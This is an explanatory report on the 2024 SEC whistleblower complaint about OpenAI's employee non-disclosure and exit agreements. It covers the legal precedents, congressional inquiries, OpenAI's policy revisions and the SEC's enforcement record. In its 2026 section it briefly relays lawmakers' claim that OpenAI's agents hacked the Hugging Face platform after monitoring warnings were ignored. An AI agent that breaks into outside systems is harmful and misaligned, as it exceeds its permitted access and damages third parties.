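# The 2024 SEC whistleblower complaint over OpenAI's employee agreements

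## What was the complaint, and how did it become public?

In June 2024 one or more current or former OpenAI employees filed a confidential whistleblower complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's employment and severance agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Nobody has published the complaint. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a seven-page letter that the whistleblowers' lawyers sent to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024, and from what the lawyers later told reporters.

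### The SEC's whistleblower programme

The SEC is the federal agency that enforces the laws protecting investors. It pursues offences such as fraud and false statements to shareholders, many of which only insiders can see. Congress created its whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act, a finance law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis.

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays for information under conditions described in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A person must volunteer "original information", which roughly means something the SEC did not already know and the person did not simply take from public reports. The information must lead to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays out 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and several whistleblowers in one case share that sum. On a $5 million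 penalty, the award would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower* guide, awards come from a special fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties, so they take nothing from investors who lost money.

Anyone with such information can file online, by post or by fax, whether or not they work for the company. Anonymous filing requires a lawyer. The whistleblower signs the form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, according to the law firm Robbins Geller's *SEC Whistleblower FAQ*. The SEC can then examine the tip without knowing who sent it, and the law requires the agency to protect the identity of every whistleblower, anonymous or not. Its enforcement staff sift thousands of tips a year. The public usually learns of a case only when the agency brings charges, so a complaint can stay with the SEC for a long time with no public sign of whether anyone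 is working on it.

The whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that OpenAI made its staff give up SEC whistleblower awards. The total awarded varies a great deal from year to year. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 and a little over $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

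### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

The complaint followed a public row over OpenAI's exit paperwork. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to accept a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bound them to secrecy, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for life. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed would breach it, Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. For many, this stake was worth millions of dollars.

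Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left without signing. TIME reported that about $2 million in equity was at stake. Kokotajlo estimated, in a thread started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, that the equity would have made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say.

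Vox later posted three versions of the exit papers. One published set, OpenAI (2024), consists of a letter acknowledging the employee's resignation and a contract with the title "General Release". The letter requires anyone with vested "Units", OpenAI's form of equity, to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release itself contains these terms:

- In return for signing, the employee keeps the Units that have already vested. The contract offers no other payment.
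- The employee must "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement "completely confidential", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family.
- The employee may not disclose proprietary information, a category that takes in policies, staffing and practices, "without the prior written consent of OpenAI's Chief Operating Officer".
- The employee must refrain from "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause has no end date.
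- If the employee breaks the agreement, OpenAI can take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
- The contract lapses if the employee does not sign within seven days.

The same release also exempts protected reports from its restrictions. Under its fifth paragraph, nothing stops the employee from "giving information to" a state or federal agency, but the employee waives any "monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf. So at least this version did not completely ban employees from talking to regulators, which is easy to miss in accounts that focus on the lifelong silence. Nobody outside the case can tell whether this version is among the documents that the whistleblowers gave the SEC.

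OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

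Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, cited documents that were hard to reconcile with that. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity wide powers to take equity back or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Piper also reported that OpenAI pressed employees to sign. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on the seven days. When another refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional chances to sell a private company's equity for cash.

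What Altman knew about the clause remains in dispute, and a signature does not prove that the signer had read it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, filed the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

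Within a week of the first report, OpenAI announced that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees, and that on 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. These promises dealt with criticism and equity. OpenAI's statement to Vox did not address confidentiality towards regulators or the waiver of recovery, which are closer to the subject of the SEC complaint.

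### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, among them Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

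The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should also let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets are protected. Finally, they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

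The signatories argued that these requests were needed because ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks a company is training a dangerous model too hastily may have no offence to report. The SEC complaint avoided this problem by challenging the contracts themselves, since impeding reports to the SEC is already illegal.

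The open letter gave few specifics about what had gone wrong inside the companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to the signatories' confidentiality agreements as one possible reason. The headline can be slightly confusing, because journalists were calling these people "the OpenAI whistleblowers" a month before the SEC complaint became public. It is not known whether any of the thirteen signatories were involved in the complaint.

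### From the filing to the newspapers

The whistleblowers' lawyer is Stephen Kohn of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington firm that specialises in whistleblower cases. As Kohn explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), the firm filed the complaint and then, on 1 July, sent Gensler a follow-up letter pressing for an immediate investigation. The firm filed the complaint in June, but the exact day is not public.

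The office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for years, also received a copy of the letter and passed it to the press. His office told the Associated Press, for its report *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter. The Washington Post broke the story on Saturday 13 July with *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). Legal Dive noted that the Post made the text available, and the law firm then released a redacted copy with a press release dated 13 July.

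That press release helped create the common impression that the complaint itself came out in July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto titled it *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) and wrote that the Post had obtained the complaint from a congressional source. Whistleblower Network News then reported that the Post had obtained both "complaint and letter". The Post's reporters said they had only the letter, which they described as referring to a separate formal complaint. Grassley (2024), writing to Altman on 1 August, likewise mentioned a copy of the letter. The law firm linked only to the letter and said in the same release that the details of the complaint had to stay confidential. So when a news story describes what "the complaint" alleges, it is almost always relaying the letter or Kohn's remarks about it.

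### What is still unknown

The number of whistleblowers is uncertain. Kohn refers to "one or more employees or former employees", and the firm's release uses "whistleblower(s)". The Post quoted "one of the whistleblowers", which suggests there was more than one, but the lawyers have not confirmed this. The number of filings is also slightly unclear, because the Post wrote of "official complaints" while Kohn describes a single formal complaint. No whistleblower has been publicly named.

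The exhibits are also confidential. In a passage of the letter quoted by Legal Dive, the lawyers wrote that they had given the SEC's whistleblower office "significant documentation" in support of four alleged violations, but they did not publish the documents. Outsiders can compare the letter with the exit papers that Vox posted, but they cannot check that these are the same contracts or see the employment agreements that staff signed on arrival.

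*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that an SEC representative declined to tell Business Insider whether any submission existed. That was a standard answer, and it leaves the whistleblowers' side as the source for the filing. Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

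The largest gap in the public account is what misconduct, if any, the contracts kept quiet. Kohn said the whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate both the NDAs and "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from ...", but he did not describe any. His wording leaves open whether the complaint documents particular events at OpenAI, perhaps involving safety or matters more familiar to a financial regulator, or only requests that the SEC find out whether there was anything to report.

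## Did OpenAI's agreements break the law?

OpenAI's contracts could have broken the law even if they never stopped anyone from reporting misconduct. The SEC has penalised companies for the wording of an agreement alone, and the whistleblowers' lawyers relied on those cases. The cases support their argument well if the contracts contained the clauses they describe. However, the exit papers that Vox posted match only part of that description, and outsiders have not seen the rest of the contracts.

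### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

In 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a), which appears in the online federal code (eCFR) as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule bars anyone from taking any action "to impede an individual from communicating directly with" SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Its one example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts certain agreements about lawyers' work for their clients.

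The wording is broad. It covers a "possible" breach, so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected, and a company can "impede" a report without preventing it.

The SEC first applied the rule to a contract in 2015, against the Houston engineering company KBR. When KBR investigated staff complaints, it had witnesses sign a form at the start of their interviews. The form forbade them to discuss the interview without permission from the company's law department and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) states that the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had kept from contacting it, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the form. The SEC still found a violation, because requiring staff to get permission from company lawyers first, under threat of dismissal, itself "impedes such communications". KBR paid $130,000.

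The SEC (2015) justified this by the "potential chilling effect" of such a ban. An employee who believes the clause and keeps quiet never contacts the agency, so an effective clause leaves little evidence. If the SEC had to wait for proof that a company had silenced someone, it would miss the cases where the clause was most effective.

The whistleblowers' lawyers slightly overstated the KBR case. They told Gensler that KBR had drafted its form before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but the order establishes only that the form predated the rule. The case still shows that a company cannot defend a clause by arguing that it wrote the clause before the rule existed.

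A more serious limitation is that KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings, which, under the order's terms, bind nobody else. The other orders the lawyers relied on were also settlements. Such orders are good evidence of how the SEC interprets its own rule, but weaker evidence of what a judge would decide if OpenAI contested the case.

### The four alleged violations

The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Reporting that a company misled its investors inevitably disparages the company, so a clause without such an exception can cover the report.

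The lawyers cited the SEC's order against the security company Brink's, which paid $400,000. According to the SEC (2022), thousands of new Brink's employees a year signed an agreement not to disclose confidential information to any third party without written approval. In 2015, shortly after the KBR case, Brink's added $75,000 in damages for breaking the agreement. It added whistleblower wording to executives' severance agreements from January 2017 but kept the old text for rank-and-file staff until April 2019.

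The SEC's summary describes a confidentiality agreement and doesn't mention a non-disparagement clause, so the case is useful mainly as an analogy. Both that agreement and the clause alleged at OpenAI broadly ban speech with no exception for the SEC. The allegation is also a poor fit for the exit release that Vox posted, because that release exempted reports to government agencies.

The lawyers alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for consent would identify a whistleblower to the company, which defeats the anonymity that the SEC's programme offers. Aaron Nicodemus of Compliance Week also reported an allegation that staff had to notify OpenAI of their communications with regulators.

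The lawyers had closer precedents for this, including KBR, Brink's and BlueLinx, a building-products distributor. BlueLinx's severance agreements mostly barred former staff from sharing confidential information unless the law compelled them to. Even then, some required them to notify the company or get its written consent. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Brings Enforcement Action For Violation of Its Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2016) quotes the SEC's reasoning that such terms made people choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. OpenAI's exit release also had a consent requirement, and it put vested equity at risk. Without a carve-out, departing employees would face the same choice with far more money at stake.

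Grassley asked OpenAI how many times since 2023 employees had sought its permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted each request. The answers would show how the consent requirement worked in practice, but the SEC could find a violation without them.

**Secrecy about the agreements themselves.** A contract that breaks Rule 21F-17(a) is itself evidence of the violation, so a duty to keep its terms secret stops the employee from showing that evidence to the SEC. The lawyers cited the SEC's order against J.P. Morgan Securities, which concerned the firm's clients, not its employees. From 2020 to 2023, the firm regularly asked retail clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to keep the settlement and the facts behind it confidential. The hundreds of clients affected could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it on their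 own initiative, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

OpenAI's exit release had a similar secrecy clause, and its short list of exceptions did not include regulators. OpenAI could reply that the separate paragraph on government agencies covered regulators. The phrase "giving information" in that paragraph seems to include volunteering it, so the release may have avoided the particular fault the SEC found at J.P. Morgan.

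The lawyers also alleged that OpenAI made staff give up whistleblower awards, and they cited five SEC orders, more than for any other allegation. Employees who sign such a waiver can still report violations, but they lose the payment Congress offered to make reporting worth the risk.

BlueLinx's agreement expressly allowed former employees to file a complaint with the SEC but required them to waive any resulting award. The company paid a $265,000 penalty, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). About 160 people had signed the waiver, according to National Law Review's *SEC Charges Another Company* (2016).

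Six days after the BlueLinx case, the SEC announced a $340,000 penalty against Health Net, a California health insurer. Health Net's original waiver named the SEC's award programme. In June 2013 the company deleted the reference but kept a general waiver, and the SEC objected to that too, according to its *Company Punished for Severance Agreements That Removed Financial Incentives for Whistleblowing* (2016). BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Fines Company for Financial Disincentive Provision For Whistleblowers* reports that about 600 employees signed agreements with the original wording. The law firm Goodwin concluded in *Another SEC Enforcement Action* (2016) that the "mere presence" of such language was enough for a violation.

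OpenAI's published exit release looks most open to challenge on this point, because it waives money from claims that an agency pursues for the employee. But OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. In a discrimination case, for example, a federal agency may seek compensation for a worker, and Simpson Thacher noted in 2016 that employers could lawfully ask staff to waive that compensation. An SEC award is a payment for information, so the waiver arguably didn't cover it. The SEC could answer that few departing employees would see the distinction, and that general wording did not protect Health Net.

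### Does the rule reach a company with no listed shares?

The rule applies to any "person", including private companies such as OpenAI, which had no shares on a stock exchange in 2024. Private companies also sell securities to investors and grant them to staff.

The closest precedent is the SEC's case against Monolith Resources, a privately held clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. The SEC (2023) fined it $225,000 for separation agreements that made some departing staff waive whistleblower awards. An SEC regional director warned that "both private and public companies" had to comply. *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2023) describes Monolith as the first private company other than a broker or investment adviser to be charged under the rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto later represented the OpenAI whistleblowers.

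Only 22 of Monolith's agreements contained the waiver, according to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023). The SEC had no evidence that Monolith had enforced the waiver or that the waiver had stopped anyone from coming forward. The agreements also promised that nothing in them limited the right to file a claim with any government agency, but the SEC still found the waiver unlawful. OpenAI's exit release also gave a general permission to report followed by a waiver of recovery, so Monolith is probably the most useful case for the whistleblowers.

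Some lawyers think the SEC made a wider rule than Congress authorised. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* points out that the Dodd-Frank section behind the rule expressly prohibits only retaliation by employers, not impeding a report, and that the rule never defines "impede". It suggests that, read literally, the rule would let the SEC charge an airline for cancelling a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with the agency. The SEC would have a much stronger case against OpenAI, which was the employer and wrote the contracts. But OpenAI could still raise the same objection to the rule, and Monolith's settlement did not test it.

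SEC commissioner Hester Peirce agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but objected to a settlement term that protected reports to every government agency (Peirce 2022, *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*). In her view, the SEC's authority extends only to the flow of information to the SEC. The lawyers in the OpenAI case complained of restrictions on reports to "federal authorities" in general, but a contract that blocked a report about dangerous AI to another agency would not break Rule 21F-17(a) for that reason alone. In practice, a ban on telling any third party also covers the SEC, so the distinction affects the remedy more than the finding of a violation.

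### Can a whistleblower policy cure a restrictive contract?

OpenAI did not answer the four allegations one by one. In a July 2024 statement that Legal Dive reproduced, spokesperson Hannah Wong said "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She added that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In August, another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the policy covered raising issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency" and that OpenAI had since updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley's office said OpenAI had not yet supplied the agreements the office had requested.

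The SEC has rejected this kind of defence at least twice. The investment bank Guggenheim Securities had a compliance manual that forbade staff to contact regulators without approval from its legal or compliance department. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Back in the Saddle*, when the SEC investigated, the firm pointed to a disclaimer about whistleblower rights in its Code of Conduct. The SEC (2021) still penalised it $208,912. The lawyers cited this case in their letter to Gensler.

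D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, went further than Guggenheim in informing its staff. In March 2017 it emailed employees that they could talk to regulators without telling the firm, regardless of their contracts. It put similar language into its reporting policy, ethics code and handbook. But it left its employment agreements unchanged until April 2019 and its separation agreements until June 2023, according to Goodwin's *Employers Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection* (2023). The SEC also found that, to receive deferred pay sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The penalty was $10 million. A lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Cases Focus on Repressive Language in Employment‑Related Agreements* (2023) thought the "asymmetry" between what the firm told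 its staff and what was in its documents had caught the SEC's attention.

So a good policy would probably not have made up for a bad contract, because a departing employee with equity at stake has good reason to follow the document that contains the penalty. A policy could still help OpenAI argue for a smaller fine, depending on what staff had read and when. The version of the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) that OpenAI later published is dated October, so it does not establish what the company told staff before the complaint.

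D. E. Shaw's penalty was also much larger than earlier ones. The SEC's previous highest penalty for breaches of this rule alone was $400,000, according to NYU Law's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*. Brink's paid that amount for illegal clauses covering at least 10,000 employees, or at most $40 per employee. Monolith paid more than $10,000 for each of its 22 agreements. Because these figures vary so much, the earlier cases give little basis for predicting what OpenAI might have had to pay.

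### What the missing exhibits would settle

The lawyers' description does not match the published exit release. The lawyers may have given the SEC other contracts, or they may have considered the release's general exemption too weak to count, perhaps because it did not name the SEC.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a carve-out has to be. Epstein Becker Green's *DTSA Whistleblower Language May Be Required, but Is It Sufficient* (2022) infers from the Brink's order that the SEC expects contracts to name the agency. Peirce warned companies not to treat the Brink's wording as compulsory. Monolith's agreements had only a general carve-out, and the SEC's objection was to the award waiver, so I would not assume that OpenAI's general wording was unlawful by itself.

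It also matters little whether OpenAI had stopped using the contracts, because the SEC penalised Brink's three years after the company replaced its wording. The lawyers called OpenAI's contracts "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether they were still in effect. An outsider could use the exhibits to check which clauses OpenAI used, in which years and for how many people. Without them, the award waiver is the allegation best supported by the public documents, and the claims about missing carve-outs rest mostly on the lawyers' word.

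### Trade-secret threats

Kohn also told The Washington Post (2024) that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. He said OpenAI warned staff that they would face "severe sanctions" if they didn't keep company information confidential, and did not acknowledge their right to give it to the government.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects such reports. Under the act, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit, but not giving the secret to a newspaper.

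Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. According to Epstein Becker Green, an employer that leaves it out loses only the ability to recover multiple damages or its legal fees under the Act if it later sues an employee who never received the notice. An omission would not by itself expose OpenAI to a fine under that law, but it would strengthen the case under Rule 21F-17(a), because an employee who does not know about the immunity may well believe the threat.

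The immunity also covers only liability under trade-secret law. OpenAI's exit release relied on contract terms that let the company take back equity, so an employee safe from prosecution could still have feared losing that equity.

### The criminal statute and the executive order

Two other authorities cited in the letter add little. One is 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which makes it a crime to knowingly harm someone, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years. The lawyers asked the SEC to make sure that nobody had violated this statute, but it covers retaliation against people who have already reported, and the letter's four allegations concern contracts that discourage people from reporting at all. The SEC also cannot bring criminal charges. Kohn called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank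 Act but wrote only that they "potentially violate" obstruction law.

Whistleblower Network News, summarising the law firm's fact sheet, miscited the provision as 18 U.S.C. 1514A, a separate section that lets employees bring civil claims over retaliation.

The lawyers also cited Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and argued that it required "nothing less" than swift enforcement across the AI sector. The passage they quoted about enforcing existing law concerns consumer protection. An executive order can influence which cases an agency takes up first, but it cannot make a contract unlawful under Rule 21F-17(a). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed an argument for urgency but did not change the rule.

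## What did the whistleblowers ask for, and what followed?

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for its old contracts and to make the company tell everyone who had signed them that they were free to report. By early December 2026 the SEC had announced no action over those contracts. OpenAI has changed its terms and published a policy that allows reports to regulators, but it began making changes before the whistleblowers filed their complaint, so the complaint's effect is hard to judge.

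### What the lawyers requested

Law360 reported that the lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance, investor or other agreement that contained an NDA. The whistleblowers could supply only the documents they had. With the full set, the SEC could count how many people had signed each version. Including investors made sense because Rule 21F-17(a) protects anyone who contacts the SEC, and the J.P. Morgan case had involved clients.

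They also wanted OpenAI to notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. KBR had similarly agreed in 2015 to contact the staff who had signed its form.

The lawyers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement but left the amount to the agency, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Finally, they wanted OpenAI to cure the "chilling effect" of its past contracts, which the law firm's press release called a "culture of secrecy". This is the vaguest of the four requests, because it would be much harder for the SEC to check whether former staff were still afraid than whether OpenAI had sent them a letter.

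By July 2024 OpenAI had dropped some of the disputed terms, but the lawyers argued that the SEC should still act, partly because people who had signed the old contracts might think they were still bound by them. Legal Dive explained that even if the newer agreements were lawful, OpenAI would need to contact those people and make up for any harm, such as withheld severance pay. Someone who left in 2022 could have read OpenAI's messages to former staff in May and still believed they needed permission to report to the SEC.

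The lawyers also wanted to deter other AI companies. In a passage quoted by Warren and Trahan (2024), the lawyers called enforcement "critical" even if OpenAI was reforming, because companies should not signal to employees that they must honour a "code of silence". I find the first reason stronger, because it applies even if every AI company has since fixed its contracts.

### How OpenAI answered Congress

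The SEC would not confirm to Business Insider that the complaint existed. Kohn said the agency had responded to it, but that may mean only that the SEC had acknowledged receiving it.

On 22 July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sent Altman questions, mostly about safety and cybersecurity, to answer by 13 August. They also asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Kohn thought these requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect. He wanted to know what OpenAI was doing to become "an organization that welcomes oversight".

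Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. His letter, as Warren and Trahan summarised it, made these points:

- OpenAI had followed its May announcement with another message to employees and updated the relevant documents in July.
- Its employee handbook made clear that staff could report to any government agency.
- It had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March. (OpenAI later gave the date as April.)

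The July update came at about the time the whistleblowers' letter became public, but that does not establish that the letter prompted it.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman the next day. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July, and he now gave Altman until 15 August to answer three questions. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received, and for records of them. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome. Since the SEC would not comment, an answer to this last question was probably the best chance of learning whether the agency had acted on the complaint.

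In public replies, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had updated its documents, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted current and former staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns and pointed to the changes it had made in May. In Press Herald's account, neither reply mentioned the award waiver or gave the numbers Grassley wanted. It is unclear whether OpenAI later sent the documents his office had requested, and no full answer has become public. Grassley was then the senior Republican on a committee with a Democratic majority, so he could not subpoena the company on his own. He later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

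On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a longer list of questions with a deadline of 22 August. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document governs if the employee handbook conflicts with an employment or severance agreement. That question was well chosen, because OpenAI had responded to a complaint about its contracts mainly by pointing to its policy.

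### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

In the October 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI wrote that it "does not prohibit" anyone from reporting concerns or giving documents to the SEC, two named employment agencies, or any other agency that enforces the law. This wording names the SEC, which the exit release posted by Vox may not have done, and it covers documents, without which a tip is easier to dismiss. But the policy did not mention trade secrets, whistleblower awards or the old contracts. It also distinguished misconduct from disagreement with "business or policy decisions", including product launches, and told employees to raise such disagreements with the teams responsible for the decisions. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but legal would therefore have been directed to the team responsible for it.

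OpenAI went further in a revision dated 12 January 2026. Staff are now "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company in advance. The authorities include Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which staff can use to report breaches of the state's frontier AI law or potentially catastrophic safety issues. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns. The compliance team reviews these with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee, although OpenAI does not treat these reviews as formal investigations.

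The revision directly addresses the allegation that staff needed OpenAI's consent before talking to federal authorities. Its main text still does not mention whistleblower awards, so a former employee who signed a waiver could not tell from it whether the waiver still applies.

In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". It justified the ban by citing the technology's importance to national security. This is perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to publicly answering Warren and Trahan's question, since it implies that the right to report takes precedence over the contract. Seeing that wording in the contracts would be more reassuring.

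The policy offers much less to people who take their concerns to anyone other than a public authority. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. An appendix says that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances.

This limit became important around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but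 not those who go to private groups or the press (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He added that he was withholding judgment on the firings until more facts were known.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had omitted those warnings from its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. This dispute is separate from the SEC complaint, but lawmakers are still asking much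 the same questions as in 2024.

### The SEC under Paul Atkins

No SEC charge, settlement or closing notice concerning OpenAI's employee agreements is public. The agency may have investigated and found too little, may have decided not to investigate, or may still have the file open. It does not normally announce that it has dropped a case. Unusually, it did publish the number of investigations it closed in fiscal year 2025, according to Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement results and priorities fiscal year 2025*, but the total does not show whether any of them concerned OpenAI.

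Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it received the complaint, left on 20 January 2025, and Paul Atkins became chair that April. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026), in *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, counted the SEC's "stand-alone" actions, which exclude routine cases over late filings and proceedings that follow from earlier cases. The SEC brought 431 in fiscal year 2024 and 303 in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. In the first half of fiscal year 2026 it brought 67, compared with 201 in the same months a year earlier.

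Other counts also show a steep fall. Including the routine cases, the SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. Foley noted that the agency had filed more than half of these before President Trump's inauguration. From April to June 2026, the SEC brought 60 actions, about 58 per cent below its average for that quarter in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026).

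The SEC says the decline is deliberate. It says it now concentrates on fraud that directly harms investors and on individual wrongdoers, and that in earlier years it misapplied resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". Hodgkins and colleagues think staffing probably matters too, since the agency lost about 1,300 employees, nearly a fifth of its workforce, between the start of 2025 and October 2025. A case about the wording of OpenAI's contracts would fit the SEC's priorities badly, because it would not require a defrauded investor and would attract media attention.

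### The Foot Locker order

The SEC still enforces Rule 21F-17(a). On 22 May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000. From July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, signed separation agreements to receive severance pay. The agreements let them file charges with government agencies, explicitly including the SEC, but made them waive "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted.

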